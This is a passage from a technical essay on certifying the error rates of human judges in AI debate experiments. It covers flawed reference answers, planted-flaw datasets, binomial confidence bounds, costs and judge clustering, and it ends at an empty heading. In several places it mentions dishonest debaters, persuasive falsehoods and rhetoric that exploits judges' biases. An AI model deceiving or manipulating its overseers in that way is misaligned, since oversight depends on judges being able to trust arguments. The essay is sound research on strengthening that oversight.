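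Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which an older test detects half of all typhoid cases. Among 200 patients with typhoid, the older test finds 100 and the new test finds 160, or 80%. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test finds 80 of the 100 patients whom the older test found, so the comparison gives the correct detection rate. If the correlation between the tests is 0.4, the new test finds 96 of those 100 patients and 64 of the 100 whom the older test missed. Its apparent detection rate is then 96%, so its miss rate appears to be 4% when it is actually 20%.

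This fits a more general pattern described in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*. Reference errors that are independent of the classifier's errors commonly make the classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors can make it look better. In the simulations of *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were correlated, because the methods assume uncorrelated errors.

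One limit holds for any correlation. A judge who is wrong either disagrees with the reference or agrees with a wrong reference, so

ε ≤ d + η.

To certify an error rate of 0.05% in this way, researchers would have to show that the rates of disagreement and reference error add up to less than 0.05%. This requires an upper limit on η, but not its exact value.

An experiment's design can introduce avoidable mistakes that the judge and the reference share. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes incorporation bias, which arises when the experts who set the reference diagnosis can see the result of the test under evaluation. The audit of recommender systems had a related flaw, because its labeling form showed people the AI judge's verdict before they gave their own. In a debate experiment, the reference panel should not see the judge's ruling. If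 the panel reads the same debate as the judge, one persuasive falsehood can also mislead both.

### Where reference answers come from

A reference can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI in dental imaging, describes experts who label the same X-ray that the AI system reads. Their labels are a fair standard for what the image shows, but not for whether the patient has the disease. Likewise, three lawyers can settle how lawyers read a clause, but not how a court would rule on it.

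Formal proof gives the most certainty. A proof assistant, a program that checks every inference, can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions. But someone has to translate the original claim into formal language, and Zhang and colleagues note that the resulting theorem may not match the claim. Formal proof also doesn't cover questions of interpretation, relevance and value, which include most contract disputes.

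Experts can dispute an answer even when a program has checked it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five groups of questions with correct and flawed solutions, for research on human oversight of AI. One group has 48 questions about Lojban, an artificial language with a formal grammar. Each question pairs a program-generated sentence, which a parser confirmed was grammatical, with a scrambled version. One of the two expert reviewers still challenged 18 of the 48 questions, arguing that neither sentence was correct, because Lojban speakers disagree about whether a certain kind of rule is binding.

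Planting a flaw gives the experimenter a step they know is false. Recchia and colleagues started with 187 questions in mathematics, science and finance that came with expert solutions. They numbered the sentences, had an AI model introduce an error and state where it was, and reviewed every result by hand. Only 95 questions passed the review. The rest were dropped because the original solution contained mistakes or was too brief to verify, or because the model had not produced a reasonable error. For graduate-level science questions, experts revised most of the flawed solutions so that they might fool a non-expert with internet access.

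This method leaves out flaws that nobody thought to plant. In the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in their dataset may differ from those made by deceptive models or models trained in debate. Planting a flaw also makes one step false but doesn't show that the rest are true, so an experimenter measuring wrongful rejections has to verify those separately.

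Expert panels can cover questions that have no formal answer. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) explain in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that medical researchers often use them because most conditions lack a single error-free test. But panels can be noisy. In *FindTheFlaws*, two clinicians answered each of 319 difficult medical exam questions, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither clinician's answer matched the official key. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed. They had mostly chosen questions that an AI model got wrong according to the key, which probably raised the share with a faulty key.

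Recchia and colleagues left those 97 questions out of their tests. They also excluded sentences on which the experts split. In arguments about contract law, for instance, 45 of the 268 sentences drew an objection from only one of three attorneys. These exclusions make the reference cleaner, but they also remove questions that judges would probably find hard, and the error rate measured on the rest does not apply to those questions. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018) warn in *Dichotomization of the reference standard* that forcing a panel to give yes/no verdicts instead hides its uncertainty about individual patients and can bias the measured accuracy of a test.

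An experimenter can also create a knowledge gap by hiding a text from the judge. Several debate experiments have done this with QuALITY, a set of questions about stories, by letting the debaters read the whole story while the judge sees only quotations. Anyone with the full text can check the reference answer. Irving and Askell tried a similar game with a photograph of a cat or a dog, in which each debater could show the judge only one pixel. These questions are hard because the judge can't see all the evidence. They don't include questions that people misjudge even with all the evidence, and Recchia and colleagues caution that success on them may not carry over to more realistic problems.

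Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research problems that scientists have since solved. Judges who do not know the outcome can assess the earlier evidence, and the later result serves as the reference. This preserves much of the difficulty of real research but leaves out questions that are still open.

### Accepting a false step and rejecting a true one

A judge can make two kinds of error on a step, and they help opposite sides of a debate. If Alice's argument contains a false step and the judge accepts it, a false claim survives and soundness fails. If the step is true and the judge rejects it, Bob's dishonest attack succeeds and completeness fails. Let a be the probability of accepting a false step, r the probability of rejecting a true one, and π the share of steps that are false. The pooled error rate is

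πa + (1 − π)r.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps are false. One judge accepts ten of the false steps and makes no other mistake. Another catches all 20 but rejects ten of the 980 true steps. Both are 99% accurate, but the first accepts half of the false steps, while the second rejects about 1% of the true ones. A judge who accepted every step would still be 98% accurate.

Choi and colleagues found a case close to this when they had AI models check one another's answers to a multiple-choice test. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time. But about 80.5% of those answers were correct, so accepting all of them would have been nearly as accurate.

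The pooled rate also changes with the mix of steps, even if the judge does not. Suppose a judge accepts 0.2% of false steps and rejects 0.02% of true ones. If 10% of the steps in an experiment are false, the pooled error rate is 0.038%, which meets a threshold of 0.05%. If 90% of the steps that debaters bring to the judge are false, the rate is 0.182%, which exceeds it. The pooled rate meets the threshold for every mix only if both a and r are at or below 0.05%, so an experimenter has to report them separately. The experimenter also has to decide in advance how to score a judge who declines to rule.

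Reference noise can affect one of the two rates much more than the other. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 steps are false and the reference mislabels 1% of steps of each kind. It then labels 198 false steps and 98 true steps as false. A perfect judge accepts those 98 true steps, so it appears to accept 98 of 296 false steps, or 33%. The same judge appears to reject only 0.02% of true steps. Including a larger share of false steps in the experiment reduces this distortion. With 5,000 of each kind, the perfect judge would appear to accept 1% of false steps, which is still 20 times the threshold.

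A judge can also reject a flawed argument for the wrong reason. In one part of *FindTheFlaws*, programmers assessed arguments about whether a piece of code worked. Recchia and colleagues reported in 2026 that when an argument was faulty, a single programmer's explanation of the fault matched the reference explanation only about 60% of the time. An AI model compared the explanations, so some mismatches may reflect different wording or several faults in one argument. Scoring only the final verdict would count a judge as correct even if they objected to a sound line of a flawed argument. This is less likely when the judge sees a single step, but an objection to a sound part of a flawed step can still produce the right verdict by luck.

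## Confidence bounds and sample sizes for rare errors

Once an experimenter has reliable reference answers, the data consist of the number of judgments, n, and the number of those that were errors, k. The true judge error rate may be higher than k/n, and the experimenter needs to know how much higher it could be. The calculations in this section assume that the judgments are independent and that each has the same probability p of being wrong. Real judges differ in skill and real questions differ in difficulty, so the next section drops these assumptions, which usually makes the required samples larger.

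### Error-free judgments and the rule of three

An error-free run of 100 judgments is weak evidence against an error rate of 1%, because judges that inaccurate would still produce one 37% of the time. It is strong evidence against a rate of 5%, for which the probability is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Somewhere in between is the rate at which an error-free run has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

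For n = 100 this gives 2.95%, the upper confidence bound at 95% confidence. The procedure for computing such a bound from the data must give a number below the true error rate in at most 5% of experiments. It meets this requirement here because 2.95% is too low only if the true rate is higher, and then fewer than 5% of experiments would be free of errors.

The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated experiments. It does not mean that these judges have a 95% chance of an error rate below 2.95%, a claim that would also require an assumption about how likely different error rates were before the experiment. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that people often confuse these two interpretations.

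A shortcut makes the bound easy to calculate. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The equation then becomes np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For 100 error-free judgments it gives 3%, very close to the exact 2.95%.

To certify a judge pool is to obtain an upper confidence bound at or below the error threshold ε. The simplest way is a zero-error test, which the judges pass only if they make no errors in a fixed number of judgments. Solving the same equation for n gives the length of the test:

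n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε).

| Error threshold ε | Error-free judgments at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.26% | 1,151 | 1,769 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 9,209 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.0005% | 599,145 | 921,032 |

The 0.05% row is the target error rate for an argument with 100 judgments that must all be right. Making the threshold ten times stricter requires about ten times as many judgments. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

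Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, use the same formula to test software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills and must not mistake a child for an adult. At 95% confidence, the formula requires 58.4, 597.6 and 1,496.3 error-free cases to support error rates of at most 5%, 0.5% and 0.2%, which they round up to 60, 600 and 1,500. They treat the formula as a rule of thumb because the software is more likely to fail on some children than on others.

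They also chose the software's cut-off age after seeing the test results, at a level that removed every error, and they acknowledge that this could make the software look more reliable than it is. An experimenter who discards the one judge who made a mistake and then reports that the others made none has the same problem. Experimenters have to set the rules for excluding judges and questions before anyone sees the scores.

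### When the judges make a few errors

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this reasoning to any number of errors. It is the rate p at which k or fewer errors in n judgments would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n judgments are wrong. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, so the equation is the same as before. The bound also equals the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, so a spreadsheet can calculate it. In the earlier example of 3 errors in 200 judgments, the upper bound is about 3.8%.

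When errors are rare, the bound is close to a constant divided by n, the number of judgments. The constant is about 3.0 for no errors, 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. To certify a threshold of 0.05%, an experimenter needs 5,990 judgments with no errors, about 9,490 with one, 12,590 with two or 15,510 with three.

Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After n judgments without an error, its upper limit is about 3.7/n, rather than the one-sided limit of 3/n. For 5,990 error-free judgments the two-sided limit is 0.062%, and an experimenter who compared it with the 0.05% threshold would wrongly conclude that the judges had failed.

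*Computation of Reliability Statistics for Finite Samples of Success-Failure Experiments* (Joshi, 2023) uses the same sum to calculate the confidence that a required reliability is met after a given number of failures. With 5,990 judgments and no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 0.05%. A single error lowers that confidence to 80%.

Estimating a rare error rate takes many more judgments than showing that it is below a limit. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue that the margin of error should be a fraction of the rate itself. A margin of 4 percentage points may be reasonable for a rate of 40% but is useless for a rate of 0.1%. They calculate that estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 40% of its value (about 0.06% to 0.14%) takes about 24,000 judgments with the usual approximation and 34,000 with Clopper–Pearson. Showing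 that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 judgments if none of them are errors.

### Why the usual approximation fails

Most introductory courses teach a simpler interval, known as the Wald interval. It treats the sample error rate p̂ = k/n as if it followed a bell curve:

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided bound. With no errors, p̂ is zero, the square root is zero, and so is the upper limit. Ten error-free judgments would "prove" that judges never err. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data many times, have the same defect, since a sample without errors can only produce more samples without errors.

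In *Much Ado About Almost Nothing*, Looney and McCracken describe a real case in which a dentist studied whether dental devices interfere with neurostimulators and observed no failures in 70 trials. The Wald method gave an upper bound of zero on the failure rate, while the Clopper–Pearson method gave 4.2%. Among the eight alternatives to the Wald method they compared, they preferred Clopper–Pearson for samples with no events, partly because it has a simple formula and gives bounds of moderate size.

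The Wald interval is unreliable even when the sample contains errors. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its coverage, meaning the share of experiments in which the interval contains the true rate. For a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval rises with the sample size to 94.5% at n = 591, then drops to 79.2% at n = 592.

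The drop comes from experiments with exactly one error, which make up about 15% of the total. Their upper limit is 0.5006% at n = 591, just above the true rate, and 0.4997% at n = 592, just below it. Experiments with no errors, another 5%, always miss the true rate. Nearly all the misses therefore make the judges look more accurate than they are.

Brown and colleagues recommend other intervals. The Wilson interval uses the standard error that would apply if the candidate rate p were true, instead of the one estimated from the sample. Its limits are

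(k + z²/2 ± z √(k(1 − k/n) + z²/4)) / (n + z²).

With no errors, the one-sided upper limit is z²/(n + z²), or about 2.7/n. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a standard prior distribution for p and takes its limits from a beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½. The table compares the four methods' one-sided 95% upper bounds when errors are rare, as multiples of 1/n.

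| Errors seen | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Jeffreys | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.71 | 1.92 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.48 | 3.91 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6.04 | 5.54 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7.51 | 7.03 | 5.85 |

The Wald bound after one error is lower than the Clopper–Pearson bound after none.

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40, and prefer the Agresti–Coull interval, a simplified relative of Wilson's, for larger samples. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user requires that coverage never fall below the stated level. An experimenter who wants to certify judges has good reason to require this.

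If the true error rate is just above 1.92/n, the Jeffreys bound is too low in every error-free run, and such a run has a probability of about e^(−1.92), or 15%. For a threshold of 0.05%, an experimenter using the Jeffreys bound would need only about 3,840 error-free judgments, but judges slightly worse than the threshold would pass about 15% of the time instead of 5%. With the Wilson bound they would pass about 7% of the time. Brown and colleagues recognized that the Jeffreys upper limit is too small at zero errors, and their modified version replaces it with the Clopper–Pearson value.

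Later assessments disagree mainly about what an interval should achieve. Bowyer and colleagues favor Wilson and Bayesian intervals for AI model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They judged the methods by average coverage in simulations where the model's true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Only about one in 2,000 simulated models would have an error rate below 0.05%, so the averages are weak evidence of how well the intervals work for errors that rare.

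*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports minimum coverage for true rates between 1% and 99%. With 250 observations, the lowest coverage of a nominal 95% interval is about 88% for the Jeffreys method and 93% for the Wilson method. Even with 2,000 observations, neither method has a minimum above 94%.

Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, point out that only Clopper–Pearson, of the methods they compare, strictly meets the definition of a confidence interval. They propose a weaker criterion, that coverage average at least 95% over each narrow range of true rates, and a method that meets it with shorter intervals. They also see little reason to replace Clopper–Pearson in large samples, where its conservatism becomes negligible.

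Another proposal adjusts the Clopper–Pearson interval so that its coverage averages 95% over the rates the user considers likely. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) finds that this works better than Wilson or Jeffreys when the rate is close to 0 or 1. However, coverage may be poor if the user's expectation is wrong, so a certification test should not depend on an expectation that the judges are good.

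Strict coverage requires only a small increase in interval width or sample size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the extra width of Clopper–Pearson intervals as a "modest cost". For a zero-error test of a 0.05% threshold, Clopper–Pearson requires about 580 more judgments than the 5,409 needed with Wilson.

### Giving good judges a fair chance to pass

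A zero-error test rarely certifies bad judges, but it also fails many good ones. If the threshold is 0.05% and the judges' true error rate is half that, 0.025%, they complete 5,990 judgments without an error with probability 0.99975⁵⁹⁹⁰, or about 22%. If their true rate is a tenth of the threshold, they pass about 74% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, their true rate must be less than one-thirteenth of the threshold. These percentages are almost the same for any small threshold, because the number of judgments required is roughly inversely proportional to the threshold.

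A test's power is the probability that it passes judges who meet the threshold. An experimenter can increase power by collecting more judgments, n, and permitting a few errors, up to a maximum of c. The Clopper–Pearson bound for c errors in n judgments must be at or below the threshold, which keeps the chance of passing judges who don't meet the threshold at 5% or less. The experimenter raises c, and n along with it, until the test has enough power.

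A test that permits one error requires about 9,490 judgments. Judges whose error rate is half the threshold make 2.37 errors on average in that many judgments, so they pass only about 31% of the time. They pass 57% of the time if the test permits five errors, and just over 79% if it permits eleven. Twelve is the smallest number of permitted errors that gives them at least an 80% chance of passing. That test requires about 38,890 judgments, in which they make 9.7 errors on average. Judges exactly at the threshold would average 19.4 errors and pass only 5% of the time.

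The next table gives the smallest test that passes good judges at least 80% of the time, for a threshold of 0.05%.

| True error rate | Passing a zero-error test of 5,990 | Errors permitted | Judgments needed | Passing the larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (a tenth) | 74% | 1 | 9,490 | 92% |
| 0.01% (a fifth) | 55% | 2 | 12,590 | 87% |
| 0.0125% (a quarter) | 47% | 3 | 15,510 | 87% |
| 0.0167% (a third) | 37% | 4 | 18,310 | 81% |
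| 0.025% (a half) | 22% | 12 | 38,890 | 82% |

If the judges' true error rate is three-quarters of the threshold, the requirement rises to roughly 180,000 judgments. The closer the error rate is to the threshold, the more data it takes to show whether it is above or below it. An experimenter therefore needs a rough idea of the error rate before choosing a test, for instance from a small pilot study whose data do not count toward the final test.

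Ivrissimtzis and colleagues accept that permitting a few failures is legitimate but prefer zero-failure tests for age-estimation software, partly because such tests are cheap and easy to repeat. In one of their simulations, however, a single outlying age estimate among 600 raised the required cut-off age to 26.9, whereas 25.1 was sufficient for a separate sample of 1,500. The case for permitting a few errors is stronger in a debate experiment, because human judgments are expensive and one careless click can fail a zero-failure test despite thousands of correct answers.

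A less common option, a randomized bound, can give a slightly tighter limit from the same number of judgments. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses one to evaluate robots, which researchers often test in fewer than 50 trials. The bound combines the observed successes with a random number between 0 and 1, which makes the confidence exactly 95% instead of at least 95%. If a human judge made 4,000 judgments without error, this method would certify an error rate below 0.05% for about 37% of random draws. No deterministic method that guarantees at least 95% confidence can certify that threshold from 4,000 judgments. However, a safety claim would be hard to defend if another draw could have reversed it.

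### Checking results early

These guarantees hold for a sample size chosen before anyone sees the data. Ray and Thakkar (2026) make this point about ordinary confidence intervals in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, a paper on certifying software failure rates. Stopping when the interval first looks satisfactory makes it miss the true rate more often than its confidence level implies. Vincent and colleagues likewise advise researchers to write down the sampling rule and the number of trials before the first trial.

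Suppose an experimenter plans a zero-error test of 5,990 judgments and finds one error. One error in 9,490 judgments would also give an upper bound of 0.05%, so the experimenter collects 3,500 more. If a second error appears, the experimenter continues to 12,590 judgments, and after a third, to 15,510. Judges whose true error rate is exactly 0.05% pass the original test 5% of the time, and each extension gives them another chance. Their total probability of passing rises to 7.6% after one extension, 9.4% after two and 10.8% after three, and it approaches 100% if the experimenter keeps extending the test indefinitely.

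Starting again with a fresh sample is worse, because a judge whose true error rate is at the threshold has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three zero-error tests.

An experimenter who wants to check the results twice can split the 5% risk of passing bad judges equally between the two checks. The judges then pass if they make no errors in the first 7,376 judgments, or at most one error in about the first 11,150. By the union bound, the total chance of passing bad judges is still at most 5%. The first check needs 23% more judgments than a single zero-error test.

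For continuous checking, Ray and Thakkar use a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for every sample size, that has a 95% probability of all containing the true rate. The experimenter can then stop at any time for any reason. The running score that Zhang and colleagues use for a series of checks gives similar protection for a single threshold, ε. The score starts at 1. Each correct judgment multiplies it by (1 − ε/10)/(1 − ε), which is slightly more than 1, and each error divides it by 10. If the true error rate is ε or higher, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

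For ε = 0.05%, the score reaches 20 after 6,656 judgments if the judges make no errors, compared with 5,990 in the fixed test. With one error, it takes about 11,770 judgments, compared with 9,490. In return, the experimenter can check the score after every judgment and continue after any number of errors. ε/10 suits judges whose error rate is about a tenth of the threshold, and a different figure would suit others.

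Stopping early because the judges have failed cannot help bad judges pass, so it requires no statistical correction. In a zero-error test, the experimenter can stop at the first mistake. Judges who err on 1% of questions would make their first mistake after 100 judgments on average, so a test planned for 5,990 judgments would usually fail them after a small fraction of that number.

### Testing many question types

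Suppose an experimenter wants separate results for 20 types of step, such as definitions, quotations and arithmetic, and judges' error rates on all of them are just above the threshold. If each type has its own zero-error test at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An experimenter who reported only the types that passed would often be reporting results that were due to chance.

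The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 types, each test uses 0.25%, and the zero-error test requires 11,980 judgments per type instead of 5,990, or 239,600 in total. For m types, the number per type is about ln(m/0.05)/ε, which grows slowly with m, but the total grows at least in proportion to m.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends correcting for multiple comparisons when evaluating AI models, but warns that the Bonferroni correction can be too strict when comparisons share test items, because the comparisons are then strongly dependent. This concern is weaker here because tests on separate types of step share no questions.

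If a debate guarantee needs every type to meet the threshold, the experimenter can require all 20 tests to succeed, and no correction is necessary. The claim is false if even one type exceeds the threshold, and that type passes its own test at most 5% of the time. However, good judges now have 20 chances to fail. Judges whose error rate is a tenth of the threshold pass one zero-error test 74% of the time but pass all 20 only 0.25% of the time. Permitting three errors per type raises the chance of passing all 20 to about 85%, but requires 15,510 judgments per type, or 310,200 altogether.

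An experimenter who isn't interested in question types still has to certify two error rates, one for accepting false steps and one for rejecting true ones. Testing both against a 0.05% threshold, with no errors allowed, takes 11,980 judgments, half on false steps and half on true ones. Judges whose error rates are both a tenth of the threshold would pass both tests about 55% of the time.

Dividing a sample into smaller groups quickly weakens the evidence, as a recent debate experiment shows. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a bias. Across all four kinds of rhetoric, this shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, a statistically significant effect. The estimates for the separate kinds were similar,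 at 7.1 to 11.1 points, but each depended on a small part of the sample, and none was significant even before a correction for testing four effects.

### Judge-hours and money

The same experiment gives a realistic price for human judgments. Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 to judge one debate in a session expected to take 15 minutes, equivalent to $18 an hour, plus a $0.50 bonus for the correct verdict. They excluded 31 of 400 submissions because the participant had failed a comprehension check or read too fast, which left 92.25% usable.

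A zero-error test of 5,990 judgments would therefore need about 6,494 sessions. That is about 1,620 hours of judging and, if everyone earned the bonus, $32,000 in pay. The table shows the same calculation for other tests. The calculation excludes recruitment fees, researchers' salaries and the cost of producing the debates.

| Threshold | Errors permitted | Usable judgments | Sessions | Judge-hours | Pay |
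|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 | 3,247 | 810 | $16,000 |
| 0.05% | 0 | 5,990 | 6,494 | 1,620 | $32,000 |
| 0.05% | 4 | 18,310 | 19,849 | 4,960 | $99,000 |
| 0.05% | 12 | 38,890 | 42,158 | 10,540 | $211,000 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 29,956 | 32,473 | 8,120 | $162,000 |
| 0.0005% | 0 | 599,145 | 649,480 | 162,000 | $3.2 million |

An AI developer could afford most of these sums, but finding 42,000 suitable people to judge one debate each might be harder than paying them.

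Judging single steps would cost less than judging whole debates. If a step takes one minute, 5,990 judgments take about 100 hours and cost $1,800 at the same hourly rate. However, that price assumes that each person judges many steps. Judgments by the same person are not independent, so they provide less information than the same number from different people.

Reference answers can take longer to produce than the judgments. Clinicians typically spent 29 minutes per question for *FindTheFlaws*. At that rate, one expert would need about 2,900 hours to answer 5,990 questions, and a panel of three would need a combined 8,700. Using questions with planted errors or program-checked answers avoids much of this work.

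### One error in a billion

Safety-critical software poses the same problem. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued that testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than three centuries. If engineers repair a fault, the program changes, and its earlier failure-free record no longer applies directly. The same is true of judges who receive new training or instructions after a failed test.

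Ray and Thakkar repeat the calculation for software that may fail on at most one run in a billion. To show this with 95% confidence, 3/n must be at most 10⁻⁹, so the number of test runs, n, must be at least three billion. They note that even this number assumes the favorable case in which no run fails. It also assumes that testers know exactly how often each input occurs in use.

Billions of test runs are sometimes feasible for computers but not for human judges. At one minute each, three billion judgments would take 50 million hours and cost $900 million at $18 an hour. Some debate structures would also require very large tests. For example, a recursive debate with three levels, in which every claim needs all of its 99 sub-claims, tolerates about one error in 19 million judgments. Testing that threshold would take about 58 million judgments without an error, or almost a million hours of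 work. Unless proofs or prior knowledge can replace part of the sample, the practical alternative is to design debates that tolerate more error.

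## How differences between judges and questions weaken a bound

If 3,000 independent judgments contain no errors, the upper confidence bound on the judge error rate is 0.10%. Few experimenters could recruit 3,000 people to make one judgment each, so they would more likely ask 60 people to make 50 each. Judgments by the same person are not independent, because someone who misreads the instructions may get many of their 50 wrong for the same reason, and someone unusually careful may get all 50 right. A person's fiftieth judgment therefore adds little information about people who did not take part.

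### The design effect

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, in this case all judgments by one judge. Its usual symbol is ρ, which here has nothing to do with the ρ-stability of debate protocols. Suppose that judge j has an error rate of pⱼ, and that the average over the whole pool of judges is p. Then

ρ = Var(pⱼ) / (p(1 − p)).

ρ is 0 if every judge has the same error rate, and 1 if some judges are always wrong and the others always right. In a pool where 2% of judges err on one judgment in ten and the rest never err, p is 0.2%, the variance of the error rates is 0.000196, and ρ is about 0.1.

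When each judge makes m judgments, the grouping multiplies the variance of the sample error rate by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The formula takes this form because each judgment is correlated with the m − 1 others by the same judge, and each of those correlations adds ρ times the variance of a single judgment. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent judgments that would provide as much information.

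With 50 judgments per judge and ρ at 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 3,000 judgments therefore carry as much information as about 870 independent ones, and the zero-error bound rises from 0.10% to about 0.34%. To lower the bound to 0.05%, the experimenter would need about 20,700 error-free judgments from 414 judges, instead of 5,990 independent ones.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Zero-error bound |
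|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 2,013 | 0.15% |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 870 | 0.34% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 508 | 0.59% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 118 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 4.9% |

In the last row, the effective sample size equals the number of judges. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same limit for patients grouped by medical practice: if all patients in a practice were identical, measuring more than one would bring no advantage.

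Groups of similar questions cause the same problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a language model on school mathematics problems that came in many variants of each template. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the model's score across samples was 2.65 percentage points. When they came from 10 templates, it was 9.24 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. An evaluation set described in *KinyaMed* (2026) has 17,942 rows, but all are variants of nine sentences.

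This applies directly to debate experiments: if an experimenter takes 3,000 steps from 60 contracts, the steps from one contract may share wording that confuses every judge. Estimates of ρ from other settings are harder to apply. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for variants of a mathematics template and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software repository.

### Why an error-free experiment cannot reveal ρ

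An experimenter normally estimates ρ by comparing the judges' error rates. If no judge makes an error, every sample rate is zero and the data fit any value of ρ equally well, so the experimenter has to assume one.

A few errors give a little information about clustering. Suppose 3 of the 3,000 judgments are wrong. If errors were independent, all three would fall on the same judge only about once in 3,800 experiments, so that result would be strong evidence of clustering. If the errors fall on three different judges, ρ is probably not large among the people tested, but the wider pool may still contain a few very careless people.

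Statistical corrections that estimate the clustering from the sample fail for the same reason. Clustered standard errors, a common correction, are zero when the sample contains no judge errors. They also tend to be too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a customary minimum of about 50 groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of AI evaluations, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly had the right coverage at every sample size. Such a model needs prior assumptions about how much groups differ, and those assumptions largely determine the answer when the data contain no judge errors.

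Qiu proposes estimating ρ from a pilot or from earlier results. Qiu took ρ from separate pilot questions and widened the ordinary intervals for the 10-template samples by the square root of the design effect, which raised coverage to 93%. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources, because predictions from smaller pilots were much less reliable.

A pilot for debate judges would have to use questions hard enough to produce errors, and the result might not apply to easier ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for example, describes an experiment in which judges see only quotations from a story. For debates between people, a statistical model estimated the typical judge's log-odds of being correct at 1.8 (86% accuracy), with a variance between judges of 0.2.

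The value of ρ calculated from that variance depends on the scale. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials* distinguishes correlations on the observed yes/no scale from those on the underlying log-odds scale. The debate judges' correlation is 0.2/(0.2 + π²/3), or 0.057, on the log-odds scale, but only about 0.024 on the observed scale, which the design effect uses. If judges had the same spread in log-odds but an average error rate of 0.1%, ρ on the observed scale would be about 0.0002 and the design effect for 50 judgments would be 1.01.

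Differences between judges can matter even when errors are rare. The calculation behind the opposite conclusion assumes that the judges' log-odds follow a bell curve, which makes a judge who is far worse than the rest very unlikely. If one judge in 200 were careless enough to make an extra error on every tenth judgment, the average error rate would rise by 0.05 percentage points. That increase would be too small to notice in a pilot with 14% errors, but it would equal the entire 0.05% threshold.

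Software engineers also have to interpret failure-free tests that may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the probability of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed, and ask assessors to state in advance how strongly they doubt independence. They find that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in the software, a long run without failures can eventually lower that confidence. In some cases, a run with a few failures would justify more confidence than one with none. Rare, long bursts of failures would also usually produce a perfect record, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence against bursts.

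### A careless minority

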